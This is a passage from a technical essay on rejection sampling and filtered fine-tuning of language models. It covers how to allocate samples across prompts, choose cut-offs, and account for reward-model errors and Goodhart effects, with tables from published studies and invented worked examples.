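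A cap can't supply correct answers for hard prompts that have none, so those prompts need more attempts. Collecting k correct responses at a pass rate of p takes k/p samples on average, so collecting five takes about 6 samples at a pass rate of 0.9, 100 at 0.05, and 500 at 0.01. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) limits the number of samples by working in stages, for example 2 attempts per problem, then 10, then 100, and reserves the later stages for harder problems. At a pass rate of 0.05, the first stage has about a 10% chance of producing a correct solution, and all three together have a more than 99% chance.

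*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) instead calculates how to divide a fixed sampling budget. The method uses trial samples to estimate each prompt's pass rate and gradient size, then allots the remaining samples to reduce noise in the overall gradient. On three mathematical benchmarks, this improved a variant of RAFT by around 1.25% at an average of 8 samples per prompt and 5% at 32. With too few trial samples, a hard prompt can appear unsolvable because every sample fails. When given more trials, the method moved more of its budget to hard prompts.

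Tong and colleagues tested two ways of dividing the places between problems. The first, Uniform, samples until every problem has 40 correct solutions. The second, Prop2Diff, makes the number of solutions proportional to the problem's failure rate, with up to 192 for the hardest and at least one for the easiest. Both limit the attempts per problem so that an impossible or misprinted one can't use up the budget. Each produced about 590,000 examples, and the control set, made with equal sampling, was the same size. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six mathematical benchmarks.

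| Model trained | Equal sampling | Uniform | Prop2Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3 | 49.2 | 49.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |

The two weaker models gained three to five points and the two stronger ones about one. Tong and colleagues suspect that the stronger models had already learned most of what they could from these problems, in which case new problems would help more than new solutions. Prop2Diff also lowered every model's score on the easy GSM8K benchmark by between 0.6 and 1.4 points. All the solutions came from a separate model, DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, so the experiment shows the effect of balance when a model learns from a teacher. A model trained on its own solutions might gain less, since it would produce fewer good solutions to hard problems.

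Tong and colleagues drew about 150 million responses, which took roughly 160 days of computing on a single A100 GPU. They estimate that much of this went on the last few problems, and that giving 90% of problems their full quota would have taken about 5 million samples under Uniform and over 15 million under Prop2Diff. This much computing may be acceptable for a public dataset that many people reuse, but a model that trains on its own responses needs new samples every round.

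### Variety in place of numbers

Many correct responses to one prompt are near-copies, so the number kept can be a poor guide to how much the model can learn from them. Yuan and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K training question and kept one correct solution per distinct list of equations. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model produced 53 correct solutions per question on average, but only about 5 distinct ones. A 33-billion-parameter model produced 89 correct solutions, but fewer than 3 distinct ones. Training on the distinct solutions improved the smaller models by five to six points but did not improve the largest.

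Yuan and colleagues explain that the largest model had overfitted the training questions, the danger Lambert associates with reusing prompts. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 increased its distinct solutions to nearly 5 and reduced the correct ones only to 82, though they did not train on that set. When they kept all the correct solutions, accuracy was similar, but the deduplicated set did better for three of four models and took much less time to train on. Deduplication also acts as a sensible cap because it limits each question according to the variety of its solutions. It works well for arithmetic because equations are easy to compare, but there is no such simple test of whether two essays or pieces of advice are really different.

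Variety can also help find solutions. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) inserts new random vectors beside the prompt for each sample so that responses start differently. A very high temperature also varies the start, but it ruins the later steps. In tests on a small mathematical model, accuracy was 21% at temperature 2 and 73% with random vectors. The paper then made eight more attempts at each of 32,737 problems that a larger model had solved at most once in four tries. Ordinary sampling solved 24% of them at least once, and sampling with random vectors solved 50%.

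The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the problems were chosen for being hard under ordinary sampling. A more useful test is average accuracy on five benchmarks, which rose from 40.3% before fine-tuning to 42.1% after training on the ordinary samples and 43.8% after training on the varied ones. Covering twice as many hard problems roughly doubled a small gain, from 1.8 to 3.5 percentage points.

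### Recovering failed attempts

Zhong and colleagues look for extra solutions among responses the filter has rejected. A model sometimes reaches the right answer partway through its reasoning and then abandons it. Their method, HSIR, searches each failed response for a step that states the known correct answer. It cuts the reasoning there and prompts the model five times to give its final answer immediately. It keeps the correct solutions, up to ten per question. This takes about a quarter of the time needed to generate complete responses. A second filter uses the model's internal representations to find and remove solutions whose steps repeat one another.

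Each Qwen2.5 model first learned to reason from about 1,000 examples written by a stronger model, then went through three rounds of training on its own responses. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three model sizes and two tasks, MedQA and GSM8K.

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR (one response per question) | 62.45 | 64.31 | 65.06 | 64.82 |
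| ReST-EM (ten responses) | 62.45 | 67.15 | 69.02 | 69.73 |
| HSIR | 62.45 | 69.16 | 70.68 | 71.33 |

Zhong and colleagues extended the comparison to five rounds on MedQA for the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy rose and then fell under STaR and ReST-EM, but kept rising under HSIR, by less each round. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the other two methods overfitted to easy questions. That fits the result, but this run covers only one small model on one task, and HSIR differs from ReST-EM in both its repetition filter and its supply of hard examples.

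A one-round test on the same model measured the two parts separately. On MedQA, ReST-EM reached 41.6%, the repetition filter alone 42.7%, the recovered solutions alone 44.5%, and both together 45.3%. On GSM8K, where most questions are easy, the filter helped more than the recovered solutions. Guiding new attempts with the correct answer, a method similar to STaR's hint, did not improve on ReST-EM on either task.

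Some recovered solutions are doubtful. In an example from the paper, the model writes that "perhaps the answer is D" and then settles on C. Because D is correct, HSIR cuts the response after the first remark, and the model trains on a guess as if it were a conclusion. MedQA questions have four options, and reasoning that considers each in turn will often name the right one by chance. For about 70% of the questions that the models never solved in ten attempts, HSIR could cut at least one response in this way. Test scores rose, so the recovered data helped overall, but the model may have partly learned to commit to an answer sooner, since its responses also became shorter.

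### Prompts the model always or never solves

There is a good argument for dropping prompts at both extremes of pass rate. Responses to prompts the model always passes use compute but provide no training signal. Prompts it never passes leave nothing to train on, and when the pass rate is very low, a rare success is more likely to be a lucky guess or a sign that the answer key is wrong. There is some support for this from reinforcement learning. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* attributes much of the advantage of GRPO, a method that compares responses within a group, to skipping prompts on which every response fails.

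In *EmbodiedMind*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this argument to a model for robots. They ran the base model several times on each prompt and labelled the prompt easy if every response was right, hard if none was, and uncertain otherwise. For fine-tuning they kept the uncertain prompts and a limited share of the easy ones. The resulting model averaged 68.72 across 18 benchmarks, compared with 66.55 for a model fine-tuned on randomly chosen prompts. On data that a simple rule could check, selecting from 50,000 prompts and training on the selection took 65 minutes, including the sampling, while training on all of them took 79. On general image questions, which needed a language model to judge the responses, the total rose to 110 minutes.

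The gain was largest on general benchmarks, at 4.3 points, and smallest on planning, at 0.4. Both fine-tuned models scored below the original model on the general benchmarks, so much of the gain came from the selected data doing less damage rather than from the model learning new skills. Wang and colleagues also do not say clearly whether the model trained on its own responses or on the answers supplied with the data, so their result is weaker evidence for filtered fine-tuning than for choosing prompts carefully.

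A practical objection to dropping prompts is that a few samples don't reliably show which ones the model always or never solves. With four samples, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.9 looks always solved 66% of the time, and one with a pass rate of 0.05 looks never solved 81% of the time. Even with 64 samples, the second prompt looks never solved about 4% of the time. Tong and colleagues found that DeepSeekMath-7B-RL could solve 90% of a set of competition problems at least once with a little over 100 attempts each, and more than 99% with enough attempts, so many prompts that look impossible only need more samples.

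The labels also go out of date as the model improves. During the reinforcement learning that followed fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues saw the share of easy prompts rise from 57% to 76% and that of uncertain ones fall from 32% to 10%. They had set the hard prompts aside for this stage and put failed ones back in the queue for later attempts, up to a limit. Developers who use only filtered fine-tuning can do much the same by retesting unsolved prompts each round.

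Easy prompts help preserve what the model already does well. Tong and colleagues found that, with a small training set, guaranteeing each problem at least one solution raised accuracy on GSM8K by about 8 points over a version of Prop2Diff that left some easy problems with none. The same guarantee did little for hard problems, which seem to need many examples each. *UniEvo-VL* (2026), a method for models that handle images and text, skips drafts that a critic finds satisfactory and trains on corrections of the rest. Scores rose most on prompts where the original model had done badly and fell by 1 to 4 points out of 100 where it had done well. Sorting prompts by their original scores exaggerates this pattern, because unusually high or low scores tend to move towards the average on a second test. The paper also notes that low-scoring prompts had more room to improve, so skipping good drafts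 explains at most part of the difference.

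## Choosing the cut-off

After gathering samples and dividing the places between prompts, a developer has to choose what fraction q of the samples to keep. A smaller q gives a better training target but leaves fewer examples, and a model trained on few examples may not match that target closely. The best cut-off therefore depends on the number of samples as well as the scorer.

### Better targets from fewer examples

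Statisticians call this a trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is how far the training target falls short of the best possible policy. Variance is how much the trained model would change if the developer drew fresh samples and repeated the round. Lowering q reduces the bias and increases the variance.

An invented formula shows how the two combine. Suppose that rewards follow a normal distribution, so that the mean gain at each q is the one worked out earlier, and that training on the qN examples kept from N samples loses 5/√(qN) standard deviations of reward:

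net gain = mean gain at q − 5/√(qN).

The square root reflects the common statistical rule that four times as much data halves the error. The 5 is arbitrary. The table gives the net gain in standard deviations.

| Kept fraction | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 25% | 0.95 | 1.17 | 1.24 |
| 10% | 1.25 | 1.60 | 1.70 |
| 5% | 1.36 | 1.84 | 1.99 |
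| 1% | 1.08 | 2.17 | 2.51 |
| 0.1% | −1.63 | 1.79 | 2.87 |

The best of these fractions is 5% (50 examples) with 1,000 samples and about 0.1% (100 examples) with 100,000. The pool is 100 times larger but the best number of examples only doubles, so nearly all the extra sampling goes into stricter selection. Selecting far too strictly is also more harmful than selecting too loosely. Training on only the best response out of 1,000 leaves the model worse than before, whereas keeping half still improves it.

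The best cut-off is sensitive to the constant 5, which is arbitrary. If it were 50, a pool of 100,000 would have the same best cut-off as a pool of 1,000 has here. A model that only has to change its style probably loses less from a small training set than one that has to learn a new skill, so the best cut-off for the same pool could depend on the task. The formula also assumes that the scorer is right, which is least safe for the top thousandth of samples.

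Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning*, analysed the same trade-off in reinforcement learning from recorded data. Their method, QFIL, estimates the value of each recorded action and imitates only those above a chosen quantile of the values available in that situation. A quantile of 0.9 keeps about a tenth of the data. They prove that the improvement is at least the estimated gain from filtering minus several penalties, two of which remain when the task is a single decision, such as writing one response to a prompt.

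The first penalty is proportional to √(e/q), where e is the scorer's average squared error. The division by q is there because a scorer that is accurate on average may still make most of its errors on the responses that the filter keeps. At q = 0.01, its typical error on those responses could be ten times as large as it is overall. The second penalty is the error from fitting a policy to qN examples, divided by q. If that error falls with the square root of the number of examples, cutting q from 50% to 5% multiplies the penalty by about 32. This is probably too pessimistic, because the proof assumes that the filter keeps the same share of actions in every situation, and in that case the division by q looks avoidable. The penalty would then grow only as 1/√q, as in the invented formula.

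Brandfonbrener and colleagues also ran a synthetic experiment. Each situation was a random number s between 0 and 1, and the recorded actions were spread evenly between s/2 and (s + 1)/2. The reward was higher the closer an action came to 1 − s, and was −1 if the action fell outside the recorded range. They trained small neural networks as the scorer and the policy on datasets of several sizes, repeating each setting 50 times. Higher quantiles gave less bias and more variance, and the best quantile changed with the size of the dataset. The experiment confirms the trade-off in a setting designed to show it, but it can't show which quantile is best for a language model.

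### Percentile behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning is supervised learning on recorded actions. Percentile behaviour cloning ranks whole attempts by total reward and trains on only the top few per cent, so it is the counterpart of filtered fine-tuning for robots and games. A 2021 comparison covered four settings for the fraction kept, on simulated robots, where data were plentiful, and on Atari games, where the training set was 1% of a large record of play. The table gives normalised scores.

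| Task | Top 10% | Top 25% | Top 40% | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots (average of eight datasets) | 56.7 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 39.5 |
| Breakout | 28.5 | 73.5 | 108.2 | 138.9 |
| Pong | 2.5 | 13.3 | 72.7 | 85.2 |
| Q*bert | 6.6 | 16.0 | 11.8 | 17.3 |
| Seaquest | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

The strictest cut-off was best on average for the robots, and using no cut-off was best for every game. The bias-variance account predicts this pattern, but the robots and games differ in more than the amount of data, and the Breakout scores varied widely between runs.

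The benefit of filtering also depends on the spread of quality in the data. The QFIL paper compares ordinary and percentile behaviour cloning on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Filtering raised the score from 49.1 to 110.1 on a mixture of expert and mediocre attempts, from 49.9 to 57.5 on mediocre attempts alone, and from 2.0 to 5.1 on random movements. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried keeping several fractions of the data and reported the best result, which overstates the benefit a little but can't explain so large a difference between datasets.

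Some datasets contain hardly any bad attempts to filter out. In *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2022) recorded about 3,000 attempts by a real robot arm under a hand-written program that usually succeeded. They argue that such data are more realistic than the mixtures in simulated benchmarks, because random movements can damage a robot. On their reaching task, the average attempt scored 0.960 and the best 0.99. Even a perfect filter could raise the average by only 0.03, so discarding attempts would shrink the training set for almost no benefit. The same applies to a language model on prompts it already answers well.

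### Long tasks and lucky attempts

In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) prove an upper bound on the reward lost by percentile behaviour cloning, which trains on only the highest-reward fraction q of N recorded attempts. The bound is inversely proportional to the fourth root of qN, the number of attempts kept, so keeping a tenth as many multiplies it by about 1.8. It shrinks with the fourth root instead of the square root because training minimises KL divergence, whereas the lost reward depends on another distance between policies, which is at most proportional to the square root of that divergence.

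The guarantees also require coverage, meaning that attempts from every starting point have some chance of reaching the cut-off. On long tasks that chance can be tiny. Suppose an agent gets each step right 80% of the time and succeeds only if every step is right. It completes 1.2% of 20-step tasks and 0.013% of 40-step tasks, so collecting 100 successes takes about 8,700 attempts at 20 steps and 750,000 at 40. In the worst cases the paper constructs, the number of attempts grows exponentially with the length of the task. A filter on whole attempts also can't combine the good first half of one attempt with the good second half of another.

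Luck is a separate problem that more data doesn't solve. In an example adapted from the paper, an agent can take a safe action that always earns 0.9 or a gamble that earns 1 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. If it tries each 50 times, the five best attempts are all successful gambles, so an agent trained on the top 5% always gambles and earns 0.1 on average. Training on the top 55% adds the 50 safe attempts, so the agent takes the safe action 91% of the time and earns 0.83 on average.

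The scorer in this example rewards every attempt correctly, but a single outcome is an unreliable measure of an action because it also depends on luck. This kind of luck doesn't affect a language model writing a single response for a deterministic scorer, since each token is added to the text so far and the same response always gets the same reward. Luck matters for agents that browse websites, deal with other people or run unreliable tests. If a developer can replay an attempt, averaging the reward over several replays before applying the cut-off reduces the problem.

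### A fixed fraction in RAFT

Dong and colleagues kept the best of K responses to each prompt, which fixes q at 1/K. Their 2023 experiments used LLaMA-7B, a model far weaker than today's, so the pattern in the results matters more than the scores. They first fine-tuned the model on dialogue responses that people had preferred. Their reward model matched people's choices on 75% of held-out comparisons.

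Each round trained for two passes on the winning responses to 2,048 prompts, one per prompt. A larger K made selection stricter and required more sampling, but it didn't shrink the training set. The table shows results at a sampling temperature of 0.85. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts held-out responses that people preferred, so lower is better. The last column is the share of two-word sequences that are distinct, a measure of variety.

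| Model | Kept fraction | Reward | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.772 | 3.781 | 0.250 |
| K = 8 | 12.5% | 2.180 | 3.953 | 0.237 |
| K = 16 | 6.3% | 2.251 | 3.953 | 0.239 |
| K = 32 | 3.1% | 2.329 | 3.953 | 0.245 |

Best-of-8 raised the reward by 1.41, and best-of-32 added only another 0.15. This is partly due to the diminishing returns described earlier. Repeated rounds also narrow the gap, because each round adds to the selection made in earlier ones. There was no sign that K = 32 was too strict, since perplexity rose by the same small amount for every K and variety fell slightly less at K = 32.

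Larger values of K also increase training time by less than the number of samples suggests. In runs at a temperature of 1.0 on eight GPUs, training took 5 hours for K = 8, 6.05 for K = 16 and 7.05 for K = 32. Training leveled off after 10 to 12 rounds with the two larger values, compared with 15 to 18 for K = 8, which offset much of the extra sampling.

Dong and colleagues also asked people to compare the models trained with K = 32 and K = 8 at this temperature. On 100 prompts, people preferred the K = 32 model 40 times and the K = 8 model 24 times, with 36 ties. If the models were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. GPT-4 preferred the K = 32 model by 48 to 37, which is weaker evidence. Both comparisons favour stricter selection, but neither is conclusive.

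Lowering the temperature partly substitutes for raising K. It makes responses better on average, so it takes fewer samples to find an equally good response, but it also makes them less varied.

| Temperature | K | Reward of the winners at the start | Final reward | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8 | 3.41 | 2.198 | 0.230 |
| 0.85 | 8 | 2.91 | 2.180 | 0.237 |
| 1.0 | 8 | 2.48 | 2.143 | 0.263 |
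| 1.0 | 32 | 3.43 | 2.294 | 0.258 |

The runs in the first and last rows began with almost equally good training examples, but the last ended with a higher reward and more varied language. The average reward of the kept responses therefore only partly predicts how well training will go. Dong and colleagues suspect that higher temperatures help the model generalise, since at 0.7 its reward was much lower on test prompts than on training prompts. They recommend the highest temperature that still gives sensible text, with a larger K to make up for the lower average reward. Above that temperature, their model began to produce strange symbols.

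### A rising cut-off in ReST

In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (2023), Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues raised the cut-off in stages while reusing a single batch of samples. They worked on machine translation with small models and a reward model that scored each translation without comparing it to a human one. For German to English, they sampled 100 translations of each training sentence, about 16 million in all. They scaled rewards to between 0 and 1 and used successive cut-offs of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, all above the average reward of the samples.

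Each stage continued training the previous stage's model at a lower learning rate, because the shrinking training sets made overfitting more likely. The human translations stayed in the pool but had to pass the same cut-off. For larger datasets, Gulcehre and colleagues used fewer stages and skipped the lowest cut-offs. The table gives results for German to English, with rewards on a scale of 0 to 100.

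| Training | Reward |
|---|---|
| Human translations only | 70.9 |
| One batch of samples, no cut-off | 71.9 |
| One batch, four stages of filtering | 77.8 |
| Two batches, with three stages of filtering after the second | 83.1 |
| Online reinforcement learning | 71.6 |

Adding unfiltered samples hardly helped, and most of the gain from the first batch came from filtering. With best-of-n sampling at inference, the best version of the filtered model also needed fewer than ten samples per sentence to match the reward that the original model reached with 200.

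Raising the cut-off in stages plausibly has a statistical advantage over starting with the strictest one, because the model learns from many examples before the later stages adjust it with few. The last stage has no more data than a fixed cut-off of 0.99 would have, but the low learning rate preserves much of what the model learned earlier. However, each stage also added as many as 500,000 training steps, so the gains reflect both stricter selection and longer training. A fair test would train with a fixed cut-off for the same total number of steps.

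Gulcehre and colleagues also varied the cut-off by sentence, since a single cut-off can leave a hard sentence with no examples. When they kept only the translations above a chosen percentile for each sentence, raising the percentile raised the reward, but gains were small beyond the 90th, which keeps about ten of every 100 translations. Results were similar to those with one cut-off for all sentences. They also tried placing the cut-off partway between each sentence's average and highest reward, which worked about as well. The number of stages and the schedule of cut-offs had a large effect.

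Human raters scored translations from 0 to 6 and rated every version of ReST above the model trained on human translations alone. But they gave the highest ratings to the version that used a single batch of samples, even though a second batch raised the reward further. Choosing the schedule by reward alone would therefore have led to too much training. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that the reward model became less reliable as the translations moved away from those it was trained on.

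### The break-even reward

The exponential weighting described earlier offers another way to think about where a cut-off belongs. After multiplying each response's probability by exp(r/β), it divides by Z(x), the average of exp(r/β) over the model's responses to prompt x, so a response becomes more likely only if

r > β ln Z(x).

*Threshold-Guided Optimization for Visual Generative Models* (Bai, Lei and colleagues, 2026) treats this break-even reward as the ideal cut-off. The cut-off differs between prompts, which is a reason to compare responses to the same prompt. It is never below the prompt's average reward, and it rises as β falls, making selection stricter. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the cut-off is σ²/(2β) above the average. When β equals σ, this is half a standard deviation above the average, and 31% of responses exceed it. Halving β reduces that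 share to 16%, and halving it again reduces it to 2%.

Calculating Z(x) requires many scored responses per prompt, and Bai and colleagues wanted a method that works with one. They replaced the ideal cut-off with a single percentile of all the scores, then fine-tuned an image generator, Stable Diffusion v1.5, with five percentiles. The table gives the scores from two reward models on one set of test prompts.

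| Percentile | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.672 | 21.20 |
| 30th | 0.711 | 21.37 |
| 50th | 0.751 | 21.43 |
| 70th | 0.517 | 21.19 |
| 90th | 0.531 | 21.26 |

Across three sets of prompts and five reward models, the 30th or 50th percentile was best in 13 of 15 comparisons. The 90th was best in the other two, both scored with CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt.

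The result shows that the best cut-off can lie well inside the range and can depend on the measure used, but it doesn't show that developers should keep half of their samples. Images below the cut-off stayed in the training set, and the loss made the model less likely to generate them. Raising the cut-off therefore turned good images into negative examples, whereas in filtered fine-tuning it would only have removed them. The percentile also didn't match the share of positive examples. Scores came from counts of how often people had preferred each image, and at the 50th percentile only about a quarter of the images counted as positive, presumably because many scores were tied.

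### Adjusting the cut-off during training

A cut-off set at a fixed reward becomes less selective as training raises the average reward. Suppose the cut-off starts one standard deviation above the average and keeps 16% of responses. If training raises the average by one standard deviation and leaves the spread unchanged, the same cut-off keeps 50%. Keeping a fixed fraction of responses avoids this, but later rounds may then discard responses that would have been among the best in the first round.

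Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *B-STAR*, chose the cut-off and the sampling temperature afresh in each round. For mathematics, they added two rewards: 1 for a correct final answer, and the lowest score that a process reward model, which judges reasoning step by step, gave to any step. To compare settings, they calculated a balance score for each question:

balance score = min(c/t, 1) × c/k,

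where k is the number of responses kept, c is the number of different correct responses among them, and t is the number the developer wants. The first factor penalises keeping too few correct responses and the second penalises keeping wrong or duplicate ones.

Suppose the developer wants eight correct responses to a question, and scores each cut-off by multiplying the fraction of that target reached, capped at 1, by the fraction of kept responses that are correct. A strict cut-off that keeps two responses, both correct, scores 2/8 × 1 = 0.25. Keeping all 64 samples, 16 of them correct, also scores 1 × 16/64 = 0.25. A middling cut-off that keeps ten responses, eight of them correct, scores 1 × 8/10 = 0.8. Zeng and colleagues calculated the average score on 600 training questions for several combinations of temperature and cut-off, and used the best combination for the whole training set. Because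 the target is a count, the score reflects the amount of data as well as its quality, but calculating it requires known answers.

Over nine rounds with Mistral-7B, the method raised the temperature from 0.5 to 1.1, with one decrease along the way. It changed the cut-off only once, lowering it from 0 to −0.1 after the first round. The table shows accuracy in percent when Zeng and colleagues allowed each setting to change.

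| Settings that could change | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46.8 | 23.2 |
| Temperature | 53.1 | 25.0 |
| Cut-off | 49.1 | 24.6 |
| Both | 53.8 | 27.8 |

Most of the gain on GSM8K came from adjusting the temperature. On MATH, which has harder competition problems, adjusting both the temperature and the cut-off gained more than the sum of their separate effects. Zeng and colleagues report that even the best fixed combination in a grid search did worse than adjusting the two during training. But the cut-off changed only once, by the smallest step available, so the experiment is better evidence for changing the temperature during training than for changing the cut-off. With Llama-3.1-8B, a stronger model, the advantage over the best competing method fell from 7.0 points to 1.4 on GSM8K and from 3.4 to 1.0 on MATH.

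B-STaR relaxed its cut-off while ReST tightened its own, because the two methods used samples differently. ReST reused old samples, and once the model had learned from the broad set, only the best of them could improve it further. B-STaR drew new samples every round from an improving model. As more of them became correct, a lack of variety became a greater risk than wrong examples, so a looser cut-off and a higher temperature made sense. A developer who reuses a batch has reason to tighten the cut-off, and one who resamples often should check whether the old value is still appropriate.

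### A procedure for choosing

A developer can begin with a pilot sample of a few hundred prompts, with as many responses to each as the full run will use. They can first plot the distribution of rewards for individual prompts, and for all the pooled responses after subtracting each prompt's average reward. If the distribution has two separate peaks, the gap between them is a natural place for the cut-off.

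Suppose 30% of responses are good, with rewards averaging 2, and 70% are bad, with rewards averaging 0. Rewards in each group have a standard deviation of 0.5. The table shows what different cut-offs keep.

| Cut-off | Kept fraction | Good responses among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 73% |
| 1.0 | 31% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 99.6% |
| 2.0 | 15% | nearly 100% |

Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 1.0 removes most of the bad responses, while raising it further to 2.0 removes the few that remain but halves the training set. A gap between peaks in the reward distribution may separate long answers from short ones, or refusals from attempts, instead of good responses from bad, so the developer should read responses from both sides of the gap before relying on it.

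If there is only one peak, the developer has to compare training runs. In the QFIL experiments on larger benchmarks, the fractions kept were 50%, 25%, 10% and 5%, which are sensible values to start with. Widely spaced fractions are more informative than evenly spaced ones, because the distance to the target depends on the logarithm of q.

The runs should have equal numbers of training steps. With 100,000 samples, a batch size of 100 and two passes over the selected data, the top half gets 1,000 steps and the top 5% gets 100, so a poor result for the strict cut-off could be due to too little training. But at 1,000 steps the strict run passes over its examples 20 times and may memorise them. The developer can deal with both problems by saving the model at several points in each run and comparing the best version from each, as long as one set of prompts is used to choose the versions and another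 to compare them.

One extra run can separate the effect of example quality from the effect of dataset size. The developer trains a model on a random tenth of the top half, or 5,000 examples, the same number as in the top 5%. Any advantage of the top 5% over this reduced set comes from better examples, and any advantage of the full top half over it comes from having more of them. Repeating each run with new random seeds shows how much the results vary by chance. If the developer also draws new samples each time, this variation includes the variance from sampling, which a strict cut-off is likely to increase.

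Loss on held-out examples can't show which cut-off is best, because each cut-off defines a different set of acceptable responses and therefore a different test. Zhou and colleagues had a similar problem with robots. They couldn't tell from the loss which policy would perform best, so they had to run each one on the real arm. Language models can be tested by generating new responses to held-out prompts and judging them.

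That judgement needs a measure other than the reward that selected the training data. This can be accuracy on new problems for mathematics and code, preferably with stricter checks than the filter used, or blind comparisons by people for open-ended writing. A second reward model costs less than human raters but may share the first one's errors. In the ReST experiments, Gulcehre and colleagues also measured BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations. They found that online reinforcement learning lowered BLEU by nearly 8 points, a problem the reward scores did not show, while ReST left it unchanged.

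The test also has to be large enough to distinguish the candidates. Near 50% accuracy, a difference of five percentage points is only two standard errors when each model answers 800 questions, though giving both models the same questions usually reduces the standard error. If two cut-offs still perform about equally well, the looser one is safer because it keeps more varied examples and depends less on how the scorer ranks the best responses.

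## When the highest scores mislead

A response can score above a high cut-off because it is good or because the scorer overrates it, and most of the highest-scoring responses are both good and overrated. Raising the cut-off therefore selects for the scorer's errors as well as for quality, even if those errors average zero over all responses. The harm depends on how large the errors can get and whether they fall mostly on good responses or bad ones.

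### Normally distributed errors

In the simplest case, the score is the sum of quality and error, which are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. Such a scorer picks the better of two random responses 75% of the time, which is also how often Dong and colleagues' reward model agreed with people. The score's standard deviation is √2, or 1.41, and the top 1% of responses by score average 2.67 standard deviations, or 3.77 points, above the mean. Because quality and error vary equally, each accounts for half of those points, or 1.88.

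| Kept fraction | Gain in score | Gain in quality | Gain in quality with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.76 |
| 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 2.67 |
| 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 | 3.37 |

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the general rule in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The share of the gain in score that comes from quality equals the variance of quality divided by the total variance of the score. If the error's standard deviation were twice that of quality, the share would be a fifth. The share is the same at every cut-off, so quality keeps rising as the cut-off rises. A developer with this kind of scorer gets a smaller gain in quality than in score, but that shortfall is not a reason to loosen the cut-off.

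### Heavy-tailed errors

Errors in the reward scores are heavy-tailed if the chance of an error exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential as that size increases. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with such errors, the average quality of the kept responses can fall back to that of the unfiltered model as the cut-off rises. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

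If the scorer's errors are normally distributed, a response with a very high score is likely to be both very good and fairly overrated. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the score is more likely to come from a single enormous error. The filter then keeps responses of ordinary quality that the scorer happened to overrate.

An invented example shows the rise and fall. Response quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer measures it exactly except for one response in a thousand, to which a glitch adds 10 points regardless of quality.

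| Kept fraction | Share of glitches among those kept | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.74 |
| 1% | 10% | 2.43 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 1.68 |
| 0.1% | nearly 100% | 0.00 |

Tightening the cut-off from the top 10% to the top 1% raises average quality, but tightening it further to the top 0.1% removes the whole gain. Because every glitch here is the same size, an even stricter cut-off would begin to select among the glitched samples by quality, and the average would rise again. If the errors have a true heavy tail, there are always larger ones further up, so the average never recovers.

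The theorem requires error and quality to be independent and quality to have a finite average. The error's tail must also be clearly heavier than quality's, and its distribution must belong to a class slightly narrower than heavy-tailed distributions in general. Kwa and colleagues prove an opposite result for errors whose tail falls faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's does. If such errors are independent of quality and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the kept responses grows without limit as the cut-off rises.

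They also looked at the tails of two older reward models. One of these, Starling 7B-alpha, gave 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat scores that were roughly normally distributed. Since sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one was so improbable that a model producing it 1% of the time would diverge from the original by 13 nats, while its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. A filter that keeps one response in 600,000 would produce the same divergence. This suggests that Starling's errors are light-tailed, though a stronger search might have found sequences it overrates more, and other reward models may differ.

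Even with light-tailed errors, a stricter filter may not keep improving quality if the errors depend on quality. In a counterexample from the same paper, quality is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scorer makes errors only on mediocre responses (those within one standard deviation of the mean). These errors are normal and average zero, but they vary more than quality does, so at very high cut-offs nearly every response kept is a mediocre one with a large error. Kwa and colleagues say average quality approaches 0. The correct limit is 1, because the best mediocre responses need the smallest errors to pass the cut-off, but they are right that quality eventually stops improving as the filter gets stricter.

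### Measured curves

Gao and colleagues measured the effect for best-of-n. Human ratings of so many responses would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences between pairs of responses. They then used a small model to select responses and the large one to score the selected responses.

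The large model's score first rose with n and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the curve fitted

true reward = d × (a − b × d),

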